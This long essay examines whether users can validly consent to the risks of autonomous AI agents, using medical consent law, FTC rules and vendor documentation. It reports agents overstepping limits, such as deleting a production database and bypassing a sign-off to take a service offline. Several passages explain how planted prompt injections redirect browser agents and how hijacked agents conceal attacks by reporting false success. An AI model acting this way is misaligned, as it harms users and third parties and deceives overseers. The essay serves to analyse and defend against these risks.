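# Can users meaningfully consent to the risks of autonomous AI agents?

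## What an AI agent asks its user to agree to, and what makes consent valid

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, email, files or payments. A chatbot built on the same model produces text for the user to act on, while an agent opens the page, fills in the form, sends the message or deletes the file itself. Vendors ask users for agreement at several points and treat their clicks, settings and approvals as acceptance of the risks.

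Informed consent developed in medicine and in research on human subjects, where it means that a competent person freely authorizes something after learning about its relevant risks and understanding them. People disagree about whether the clicks a user makes to start an agent meet that standard, and about whether a consumer product should have to meet it.

### What changes when software acts

The difference between a chatbot and an agent is clearest when something goes wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) opens with three failures. In February 2023 a journalist spent two hours trying to get Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary search while it produced declarations of love, but he could close the window. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it after the deletion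 was complete. In the same year Amazon's Kiro agent, which had a bug to fix, used an engineer's elevated access to bypass a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost that service had never dealt with the agent or agreed to any risk from it.

Wang and colleagues then coded 695 incidents from two public repositories. They found twelve kinds of failure, and all twelve occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent led the work. What a user could know, see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did before the user was next involved. The repositories collect publicly reported harms, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, and the reports had too little detail to support more than two levels of autonomy. Still, the cases are decent evidence that the model's name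 alone doesn't tell a user what risks she is consenting to.

People choose how much an AI agent does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. It separates autonomy from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every action. The paper describes five user roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its running example, a user asks for research on the economic impact of generative AI. If she is an operator, she plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. If she is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research, and she can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over directly.

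An autonomy setting determines which actions an agent may take without asking its user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes one for the company's Claude-based browser agent. In Manual mode, the agent asks for approval before it acts. In Auto, software checks each action, blocks those it classes as unsafe and sometimes stops to ask. In Skip, the agent acts without pausing and without automatic checks. Many users will never change the setting, so the default is important. Anthropic describes the modes of its coding agent, Claude Code, as different trade-offs between convenience and oversight, which is a fair description of the choice in both products.

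Tools also give outsiders a way to influence an agent. Prompt injection is text planted in a page, message or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes an innocent-looking to-do list with invisible text that tells the agent to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. The agent may mistake that text for the user's own request. A user can therefore authorize one task and have the agent carry out a stranger's instructions.

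### Six points at which the user agrees

Suppose a user has a browser agent that is signed in to her email and has her card details. She asks it to book a trip within a budget and to clear out old mail. Both tasks are ordinary, but a mistake in either can lose her money or records. She may face up to six requests for agreement.

| Point of agreement | What she does | What the vendor takes her to accept |
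|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Clicks a button or ticks a box when she opens the account (clickwrap) | General rules, including who answers for the agent's actions |
| Risk warning | Reads it, or carries on past it | Use of the product despite the dangers it names |
| Autonomy setting | Picks a mode, or leaves the default | Whole kinds of action without a further question |
| Task instruction | Types what she wants | The goal, with most of the steps left open |
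| Plan preview | Approves or changes a list of intended steps | The sites and steps on the list |
| Permission prompt | Allows or refuses one action | That action, and sometimes later ones on the same site |

The example is hypothetical for at least one product, Claude in Chrome, because Anthropic blocks purchases and permanent deletions in every mode. The six points also occur unevenly within this product. In the older version of its side panel, a user in Manual mode sees a plan that names the websites and the approach. Once she approves it, the agent works independently within it, but still checks with her before sensitive actions such as downloads. The newer panel shows no plan. The agent may ask a question or two before it starts, then requests approval for each action, and one of the buttons allows everything on the current website.

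A user also can't always tell what a setting commits her to. Anthropic describes Skip as a mode in which the agent does not pause to ask. Later, the same guide says that changing permission settings, granting authorization and entering potentially sensitive information into websites need explicit permission in every mode. A careful reader could not be sure whether she would see a prompt.

Of the six, only the task instruction starts with the user. The vendor writes the terms, the warning and the menu of modes, and the agent generates the plan. The user is asked for broad agreements first, when she knows least about what will happen, and for narrow ones in the middle of a job she delegated so that she wouldn't have to watch it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to an inherited model of consent as a single event, in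 which one person grants one service permission for one stated purpose. The report comes from a three-day workshop of thirty experts, so it is informed opinion, not measurement. But the travel booking doesn't fit that model, because one typed sentence sets off searches, form-filling and payment across several companies' sites. Whether approving the task covers all of those steps is a question of scope, meaning the set of actions that a given act of consent permits.

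### The usual conditions of valid consent

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) report wide agreement in the literature on five elements of informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and the consent itself, which they analyse as authorization.

On their account, competence is the ability to perform a task, so whether someone is competent depends on the task. A patient may be able to weigh a simple procedure but not a technically complicated one. By the same reasoning, an adult who can choose a hotel may not be competent to judge a mode that switches off all checks on an agent with access to her inbox.

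Disclosure gives users the material facts, those a reasonable person in their position would want before deciding. Faden and Beauchamp deny that disclosure is strictly necessary for informed consent. A physician who is about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent even if nobody has told her anything about it, and a security researcher who studies prompt injection could presumably do the same with a browser agent. Both already understand what they are agreeing to, and disclosure is the usual way to give people that understanding.

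Voluntariness rules out coercion, which most philosophers take to be a threat to make a person seriously worse off unless she agrees. Vendors rarely make such threats. The more likely problem, which Singh (2022) finds common in computing in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, is that the person consenting faces an imbalance of power or information and has no practical choice but to agree. However, a lack of good alternatives doesn't by itself invalidate consent. Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, points out that a rich patient whose only alternative to a very unpleasant drug is death can still validly agree to take it. Singh also requires that the person pay adequate attention when consenting, which seems easy to satisfy in a surgeon's office but much harder when the request appears in a pop-up.

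Authorizing something takes more than going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a patient, John, who assents to a treatment plan because his doctor ordered it. He submits to the order but does not authorize the treatment. A person who authorizes something takes responsibility for it and transfers to someone else her authority to carry it out, and she must understand that she is doing both. She can authorize one specific procedure or give broader authority under general guidelines, so an instruction like "clear my old mail" is not defective just because it is broad. But a user who clicks "approve" to get a box off her screen is closer to submitting, as John does, than to authorizing the agent's action.

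The sharpest dispute is over whether people must understand what they are authorizing for their consent to be valid. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that they must, in addition to being competent and acting voluntarily. Eyal reports a rival view, on which a fair opportunity to understand is enough. On that view, if a researcher explains a trial clearly and the volunteer does not bother to listen, the consent is valid because the researcher has done her part. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) also challenges autonomous authorization as the test of validity in clinical research.

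If valid consent requires only an opportunity to understand the risks, a plain warning on the vendor's help page may be enough, even for users who skip it. If it requires actual understanding, the warning doesn't help until the user understands it. One version of the more lenient view holds that consent rules exist only to prevent abuses such as fraud. Eyal objects that a doctor who discovers that her patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even though nobody has deceived the patient. A vendor that can see its users dismiss a warning within a second or two is arguably in the same position as that doctor.

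### Consent as authorization and consent as procedure

Much of the confusion in arguments about consent by click comes from two meanings of "informed consent", which Faden and Beauchamp separated forty years ago. In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorization, which means that a person intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. In the second sense, it is whatever satisfies the rules of the institution that asks for it. A hospital can require a signature, a witness or a day's wait, and a consent is "effective" when it follows the procedure.

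A person's informed authorization and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old who decides after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent is not legally valid. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not.

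Agents produce both mismatches. A user who accepts terms without opening them and keeps the default permission mode has completed the vendor's procedure, but that doesn't show that she understood prompt injection or meant to bear the harm it could cause. Conversely, a user of Claude in Chrome could understand the risks well and want the agent to buy her a ticket, and the product would still block the purchase.

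Faden and Beauchamp accept that institutions need rules they can monitor and that courts need some way to settle who was responsible for an injury. But they hold that consent in the first sense, genuine authorization, should be the benchmark for consent in the second, compliance with the rules. They offer a comparative test because no particular pass rate, whether 60% or 100%, could show that a set of rules is acceptable. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more genuine authorizations, rejects fewer genuine ones and lets through fewer that are not genuine. A vendor could apply this test to two permission screen designs by asking users afterwards what they thought they had allowed.

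One objection to applying any of this to software is that Faden and Beauchamp themselves confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research. They grant that the first sense could extend to everyday acts such as "hiring an agent" (they meant a person), but deny that the term has historically been used so broadly. Eyal adds that most commercial transactions carry no legal duty to disclose all relevant information and check that the buyer has understood it. Someone who has sold a car also cannot withdraw her consent, whereas a patient usually can.

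The objection is a good reason not to require surgical-style consent for every browser extension, but it gives less support to the claim that a click is enough. On Eyal's account, the need for robust consent varies even within medicine, increasing with the risk and impact of the intervention, the privacy of the affected area, and how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. An agent that summarizes public web pages rates low on all of these factors. One that can read a person's correspondence and spend their money unsupervised rates considerably higher, though a botched booking does less harm than a botched operation.

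### Three answers

Some hold that consent suffices, and that an adult who was fairly warned and chose her settings is responsible for the result. Anthropic comes close to this in practice when it tells users of Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" taken on their behalf. Others think that consent is inadequate now but that better design can make it suffice. Singh wants agents that can reason about whether consent is valid, and *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends permission systems that separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A third group doubts that consent can suffice, however well the screens are designed. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on social robots, argues that no amount of information yields consent if the system has steered the user to her decision. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent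 could cover bystanders who never used the agent.

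## Which risks a user must be told about

An agent can fail in more ways than any vendor could list, so a duty to disclose needs a rule for deciding which risks are material. Courts developed the main rules in disputes between patients and doctors, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive selling, also has one.

### Four tests of materiality

The oldest rule lets the medical profession decide which risks to disclose. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 English case, a doctor who didn't tell a patient about a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted this as proper. Most American courts that considered the question applied a similar rule, based on what physicians in the community customarily told their patients.

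The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, challenged the professional rule in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, who had back pain, developed paralysis after a spinal operation and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but had not mentioned it because he thought it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and worried that courts would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of silence. They also held that the decision about treatment belonged to the patient. Under their test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably give the risk weight when deciding whether to go ahead. They did not base the test on what the actual patient would have cared about, since a doctor can hardly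 know that.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court made disclosure depend partly on the individual patient. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The shoulders stuck, and the baby suffered severe disabilities. The court dropped the Bolam test for disclosure and held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

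In its policy statement on deception, which applies to sellers, the FTC (1983) treats information as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or her conduct regarding it. The commission presumes that information is material if it concerns safety or cost, or if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it to evaluate the product. The inclusion of conduct matters for agents, since a warning might not stop a user from signing up but might lead her to keep the agent away from her bank account.

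Even a material omission may be lawful, because the FTC treats silence as deceptive only if it leaves a misleading impression. But the FTC can still find the silence unfair, as it did in a case against the tractor maker International Harvester (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1984). Hot fuel could shoot out of the tractors' tanks when a farmer loosened the cap, and sometimes it caught fire. The record contained more than 90 such incidents, and witnesses identified twelve with significant burns, one of them fatal. The incidents were rare for the number of tractors in use, and a farmer could stay safe by leaving the cap on. But the company had known of the hazard for seventeen years before it told customers directly, and customers who didn't know about the hazard could not reasonably guard against it.

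Of the four tests, the FTC's fits agents most directly because it was made for products. The medical tests apply to software only by analogy, because the D.C. Circuit based the physician's duty partly on the patient's "well-nigh abject" dependence and on a kind of trust that goes beyond an ordinary sale. Still, someone who can't inspect an agent's workings also depends heavily on its vendor for information.

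### Why a percentage does not settle it

The UK Supreme Court said that materiality cannot be reduced to percentages. Besides the size of a risk, its judges considered how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much she wanted the benefit, and what the alternatives and their risks were. The D.C. Circuit weighed the incidence of injury against the degree of harm, so even a very small chance of death or serious disablement could be significant. *Health Law* (2012), in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes *Arato v. Avedon*, in which physicians did not have to give a patient with pancreatic cancer his statistical life expectancy, mainly because statistics are of little use in predicting one person's future. A vendor could likewise warn users of a danger before anyone has a reliable estimate of how often it occurs.

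The severity of an agent's mistake depends largely on whether the user can undo it. Neither court listed reversibility as a separate factor, but it directly influences how much a harm affects someone's life. A user can restore mail that an agent moves to the trash by mistake, but she can't get back bank statements it sends to a stranger. A leak that happens once in ten thousand tasks may therefore be material even if a misfiling that happens once in a hundred is not.

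Repetition also affects which risks a user must be told about. A patient usually has a given operation once, but a user may run an agent all day. If she gives it twenty tasks a day and it makes a certain mistake in one task out of a thousand, she can expect that mistake about once every fifty days.

Whether a risk would change a user's decision also depends on her circumstances. Someone who could book a trip herself in ten minutes loses little by refusing the agent, so even a modest risk could reasonably change her mind. Someone with a disability that makes browsing slow and painful has more to gain and might readily accept the same risk, but both users need to be told about it.

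The vendor also has some choice over which event to describe. In *Montgomery* the lower courts looked at the risk of grave injury to the baby, which was about 0.2% for nerve damage to the arm and below 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death. The Supreme Court looked at the emergency itself, which was far more likely and was dangerous and frightening for the mother whatever happened to the baby. An agent vendor could repeat the lower courts' mistake by reporting how often customers lose money to planted text, which may be very rare, but not how often the agent obeys such text.

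### The tests applied to agent risks

The verdicts in this table are reached by analogy and are not rulings. They apply to an agent that can read a user's email and files and spend money with her payment card.

| Risk | Reasonable user (*Canterbury*) | Particular user (*Montgomery*'s addition) | Consumer's choice or conduct (FTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchase | Material if she can't get a refund | Stronger if the vendor knows her budget is tight | Material: cost |
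| Deletion | Material if permanent | Stronger for someone who keeps the only copy of a record | Material: she might make backups first |
| Data leak | Material | Stronger for a therapist, or someone hiding from an abuser | Material: she might not connect her inbox |
| Manipulation by planted text | Material, even if rare | Stronger for someone who gets much mail from strangers | Material: a hidden hazard she can partly avoid |
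| Runaway cost | Material if charges have no cap | Stronger if she pays for usage out of her own pocket | Material: cost |
| Legal exposure | Probably material | Stronger for members of regulated professions | Probably material, but may need evidence |
| Harm to others | Uncertain | Material if the vendor knows she would care | Uncertain without evidence that buyers care |

The table has no column for the professional test because the result would be nearly the same in every row. The test would require whatever disclosures agent developers customarily make, and most developers disclose very little about safety. Because the industry is young, this is close to what the D.C. Circuit feared, that the lack of a custom would be mistaken for a custom of silence.

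The reasonable-user and particular-user tests can require different warnings when the vendor knows something unusual about the customer. A surgeon learns about a patient by talking to her, but a company with millions of users can't talk to each one. Its agent may be reading a user's mail, though, which could show that she is a therapist or that she has moved to escape someone. If "should know" covered everything an agent could work out from an inbox, the vendor would have to search private correspondence to write better warnings, which few users would want. The vendor could learn most of what it needs by asking at set-up whether the account holds other people's confidential information.

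Legal exposure is a less familiar risk than the others. Some browser agents get past the measures websites use to block bots, and Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet, a browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent. That threat concerned Perplexity's product and doesn't mean that users are liable. Still, a reasonable person would probably want to know if her agent might break a site's rules while signed in under her name.

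Harm to others fits these tests badly because they were built around the person who decides, though they don't exclude it altogether. The worst injuries in *Montgomery* were to the baby, and the FTC's statement cites a legal definition under which "sentimental considerations" can be material as well as financial ones. But harm to people like the customers cut off by the Kiro outage counts only if the user would care about it.

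Users don't need to be told about every risk. The D.C. Circuit found no duty to warn of dangers that a person of average sophistication already knows, such as infection after surgery. Most people now know that AI systems make mistakes, so a warning that says only this adds little. Far fewer would guess that their agent can follow instructions it reads on a web page.

### What developers disclose now

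*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 business tools. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. They found no results from the developer's own safety testing for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents that operated at the frontier of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the *Further Details* page on the project's website.

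The four agents with their own system cards, documents in which developers describe a system's risks, tests and safeguards, were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies gives the number of such cards as two, without explaining the difference. Other developers tend to rely on documents about the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues point out that tests of the model alone can miss behavior that matters for safety, because much of it comes from the planning, tools and memory added to the model.

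The Index measures what companies publish, so it can't show for certain how safe their agents are. The researchers used public documents and didn't test the products, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing scores the same as one that doesn't test. Only four of the 30 developers' entries drew substantive corrections. Some companies have probably published more since the cutoff.

Even a good system card is of limited direct use to an ordinary user. According to the Index's summary, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers compliance with usage policies, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomy. Regulators and security researchers have good reason to want all of this, but a woman deciding whether to let an agent clear out her old email would have to work out for herself which of these topics are relevant to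 her decision. Publishing a card is therefore not enough to inform users, just as handing a patient a stack of trial reports is not enough to inform her about an operation. Cards do help users indirectly, since journalists and researchers can read them and pass on what matters.

### Failures in a developer's own testing

Developers often learn about a failure before any customer encounters it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. It is not obvious whether OpenAI needed to tell its customers about this before they used its products.

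The Harvester case gives some support for a duty to tell users. The company learned about the fuel hazard from accident reports and its own tests, and the judge who first heard the case held that by 1963 it had a duty to warn its customers because of what it knew. However, Harvester was testing the tractors it sold, whereas agents in an internal evaluation may use models, tools and permissions that no customer gets. They may also be given tasks, such as hacking exercises, that a person booking a hotel room would not give her agent.

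In an older complaint, the FTC (1982) alleged that the makers of the Jeep CJ had failed to disclose that it handled differently from an ordinary car in sharp turns under "reasonably expected driving conditions". That phrase suggests a standard for agents. A failure in testing is material if the released product could fail in the same way under conditions its customers can reasonably be expected to meet. The break-in itself probably wouldn't be material to the woman booking a trip. It would matter much more to a business planning to have agents test its own security, because an agent that strayed outside the test could attack somebody else's systems.

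In both cases, customers must rely on the developer to check whether the released version behaves the same way. It seems reasonable to expect the developer to run that check after a serious internal failure and publish the result, whether or not it is reassuring.

### The case against telling users everything

The courts that widened the duty to disclose also limited it. The D.C. Circuit thought it unrealistic to expect physicians to discuss every risk, however remote, and mostly unnecessary for patients. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". If an agent's warning screen lists forty possible failures, users can easily miss a serious one, such as planted text that can expose their bank statements, among minor ones like a misspelt name or a slow page. A long list also helps the vendor, which can point to the relevant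 warning after something goes wrong.

Another argument for saying less is that warnings scare people away from things that would be good for them. The surgeon in Canterbury and the obstetrician in Montgomery both believed this. The obstetrician testified that if she mentioned the risk, most women would ask for a caesarean. Both courts rejected this argument as a general reason for silence, and the UK court treated her testimony as further support for disclosure because it showed she knew the risk would affect her patient's decision. By the same reasoning, if a product manager wants to cut a warning because it would reduce sign-ups, the risk it describes is material.

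The objection to long lists is sound, but a vendor can meet it by ranking the risks and disclosing them in layers. The first screen would list the few harms that are severe, hard to undo and that the user is unlikely to think of. A second layer would cover common mistakes the user can fix, and a reference document would cover the rest. Some warnings can wait until they are relevant, such as when the user first turns on usage that costs extra. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a patient may choose not to hear about the risks, and a user who doesn't want the details could likewise stop after the first screen.

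The FTC's past decisions show both the use and the limits of layering. The FTC accepted fine print as reasonable for a qualification "of only limited relevance", but found it inadequate for correcting a misleading impression. In a contest case, it accepted that the body of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter. So a material risk should be disclosed in a step the user must complete, and a linked help page is a poor place for it.

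A warning also has to name the harm. From 1963, Harvester's manuals told farmers not to remove the cap from a hot or running tractor, but never mentioned that fuel could erupt from the tank. The FTC found that this omission led readers to attach less significance to the warning. Under the program that finally satisfied the commission, Harvester sent some 630,000 customers a letter that described the eruption and the danger of fire, and offered them a safer cap for free.

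But layering lets the vendor choose the order in which risks appear, and a vendor has an obvious reason to put its most embarrassing risk on a later page. The D.C. Circuit addressed the same problem in medicine by holding that the law, not the profession, sets the standard for disclosure. A regulator could do something similar for agents with a fairly simple rule, such as requiring any serious harm the user can't undo to appear on the first screen.

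## What vendors' prompt-injection warnings tell users of browser agents

Prompt injection can cause serious harm that the user can't undo. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity have all made browser agents and mention the danger in their documentation, but some of their warnings would be much more useful than others to someone deciding whether to use the product.

### How a web page can turn an agent against its user

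A language model processes the user's request and the content of a web page as one stream of text. In August 2025 the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Perplexity's Comet did nothing to separate the two. The software developer Willison (2025) explains in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. The Decoder reported that attackers didn't need to own the page, because they could hide commands in a comment.

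Developers can label which text comes from the user and which comes from elsewhere, but a model may still confuse them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how closely a model's internal representation of a planted command resembled its representation of a user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time where the resemblance was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. An outsider can therefore influence whether the model obeys a planted command by changing how it is worded.

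The harm comes from what the agent can reach. A browser ordinarily stops one site from reading another site's data, but an agent that works across tabs with the user's logins can carry information from one site to another. The University of Sydney (2025) makes this point about agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser, where the access that lets the agent do its job also makes it vulnerable. In a later attack on Comet, the attacker could reach a user's email and calendar just by getting a malicious link in front of her. The security writer Schneier (2025) cites the attack in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* as a reason AI systems aren't ready to be personal assistants.

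The user may also get a false account of what happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that scored attackers on whether the agent took the harmful action and whether its reply concealed the attack. In one example, a user asks for a five-star review, and the planted text tells the agent to post a one-star review and report that the five-star one is up. In the one successful attack on a leading model in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the agent leaked data and reported only that the ordinary task had succeeded. One case can't show how often this happens, but it means that an agent's report of success is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

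### Why vendors call the problem reduced but not solved

Google says the model that plans its agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it is exposed to untrusted pages. Google therefore uses a second model, which never sees the untrusted content, to check those actions. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, and the user has to confirm critical steps.

Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The company trains its models to resist a growing library of known attacks, scans incoming pages with detectors it calls probes, and runs a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target" and adds each new attack that succeeds to the library. This is a sensible way to improve, but somebody has to discover each new kind of attack before the models can learn from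 it.

Willison worries that talk of layered defences creates a false sense of security, because if an attack is harder but still possible, someone will get through. He has a point that this risk differs from an ordinary fault, such as a bad brake, because an attacker can try many versions of a message and keep the one that works.

### What the published attack rates measure

Anthropic's newest figures come from attacks that professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by trying to break into it) devised against its models. Without added safeguards, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5. With the probes and the action classifier both running, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic says it checked the successful attacks by hand and all were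 in low-severity scenarios.

That is a large improvement. In 2025, before the first pilot of the Chrome extension, Anthropic ran 123 test cases across 29 scenarios, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards, according to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The tests have changed since then, so comparing the two sets of figures gives only a rough measure of progress.

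The results depend heavily on which attacks a company tries. On Anthropic's older test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 even without the probes and classifiers, so the company replaced it with a harder test, on which the same model failed 3.8% of the time. On the harder test, the best safeguards available in November 2025 lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. A result of "0%" today means that the current defences stopped the attacks in the current test.

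Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts behind these percentages, which makes the zeros hard to interpret. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. The percentages also leave out attacks the model never encountered.

Anthropic's help page for users gives a different figure, an attack success rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8 in an internal test that combines known effective techniques. This can't be compared with the 0.3% for Fable 5, since both the model and the test differ, and most readers couldn't say which figure applies to the agent in their browser. Both figures are rates per attack, so to work out her chance of harm, a user would also need to know how often the pages and messages she gives the agent contain an attack, and how even a small risk adds up over many tasks.

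### The five warnings compared

The help pages describe what could happen better than one might expect. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that hidden instructions could make the agent post private information from the user's email on a public website or send the user's messages to an outside service. In Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the user wants to order ingredients, but hidden text on a recipe page sends the agent to another site to collect sensitive information. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a malicious comment directs an agent looking for a restaurant to take a password reset code from the user's Gmail. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, so its warning is evidence of past practice.

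Perplexity is harder to assess. Morales's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, a help article for company administrators, says that Comet has a "defense-in-depth" design against prompt injection but doesn't explain what an attack could do. Perplexity may well tell ordinary users more elsewhere. The AI Agent Index records that the company has safeguards against prompt injection and that its safety testing covers such attacks.

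| Vendor and product | Where the warning appears | Harm it names | Likelihood | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Help page | Theft of data such as bank statements | Under 0.08% per attack in one internal test | Use a separate browser profile; avoid sensitive accounts; stop if the agent acts oddly |
| Google, auto browse | Help page; a pop-up covers responsibility | Private information published or sent to outsiders | No figure | Monitor tasks; review confirmation requests |
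| Microsoft, Browse with Copilot | First-use dialog and help page | Collection of sensitive information | No figure | Monitor closely; avoid sensitive data; start with trusted sites |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Help page, with a link to the system card | Theft of a password reset code | No figure on the help page | Monitor; enable only the apps a task needs; log out afterwards |
| Morales for Perplexity, Comet | Help article for administrators | None | No figure | None specific to prompt injection, though administrators can restrict sites |

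Four of the five warnings name a harm in terms an ordinary reader can follow. That makes them more informative than International Harvester's manuals, which never mentioned the eruption. Their placement is weaker. Microsoft shows the risks in a dialog when a person first uses the feature, so she at least sees them before she starts, but a help page reaches only the people who look for it.

Only the Anthropic page includes a number for likelihood. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI say that their safeguards reduce the risk without removing it, which is true of almost any product and gives users little to weigh. A vendor that doesn't know how often attacks occur in ordinary use could say so, which would be more informative than a general remark that some risk remains.

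The precautions vary most in quality. Anthropic's advice to use a browser profile that isn't signed in to sensitive accounts is good, because it limits the damage even if the agent is fooled and nobody notices. Microsoft similarly suggests deleting the browser's cookies or starting with a new profile, but for a different reason: Copilot can use those cookies, so it is automatically signed in to any site where the user is. Both steps are within an ordinary user's power, although not everyone will know how to do them.

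Advice to stay on trusted sites is of limited help because those sites can also contain text written by strangers, such as emails in a Gmail inbox or reviews on a reputable shopping site. Anthropic partly addresses this by telling users to avoid sites with user-generated content from unknown sources, but a user who followed that advice strictly couldn't let the agent read her email.

Some of the advice also conflicts with the reasons for buying the product. Anthropic promotes Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards and vendor portals, where it works through the user's existing logins. Its safety page strongly advises against using the agent in work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites that contain other people's personal information. A few dashboards may contain neither kind of data, but a company that sells an agent for office work can't reasonably assume that customers will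 keep it away from office data when doing so would remove most of the benefit.

### Whether a user would notice

Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" when using auto browse. Microsoft and OpenAI also tell users to monitor their agents, and Anthropic asks them to watch for unexpected behaviour. This advice assumes a person paying normal attention can tell when an agent has started following someone else's instructions.

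In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that assumption with 303 people. They built nine agents for tasks such as answering email, choosing a job candidate and booking travel, and secretly compromised all of them. They assigned each participant three tasks and one of three kinds of warning: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

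Even on that generous measure, 8.6% of participants noticed something when shown the disclaimer, 20.0% when shown the reminder and 25.0% when shown the alert. Only 24% remembered seeing the disclaimer, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants had said they were confident they could spot problems with AI.

The alert helped most where people could easily check the result. It raised the share who noticed the problem from 9.8% to 50% on a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% on the email task. The email result is more worrying for a browser agent, since the compromised mail agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. A real alert would also depend on the vendor's detector, so users would see no alert for an attack that the detector missed.

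Many participants who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product. A vendor's list of safeguards could have the same effect.

These percentages may not apply directly to Chrome or Edge. Li and colleagues used their own agents, and participants had none of their own money or mail at risk. The introductory tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task, so the study doesn't measure how well people do when they are deliberately watching for trouble. A browser agent also moves a visible cursor around a visible page, which may make some attacks easier to spot. The paper reports group sizes inconsistently, with about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Still, participants noticed so much less than they would need to that advice to monitor the agent looks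 unreliable as a main defence.

The advice to monitor the agent is also hard to follow. Google allows subscribers on its most expensive plan 200 multi-step requests a day, and watching each one for three minutes would take ten hours. Its Gemini Spark assistant can continue some tasks in a remote browser after the user has closed her device. OpenAI let users schedule ChatGPT agent to repeat a task every day, week or month. People want these features because nobody has to watch, so a user who monitors every task loses much of their benefit. If she does spot a leak, she can stop the agent before its next action, but she can't recover the leaked data.

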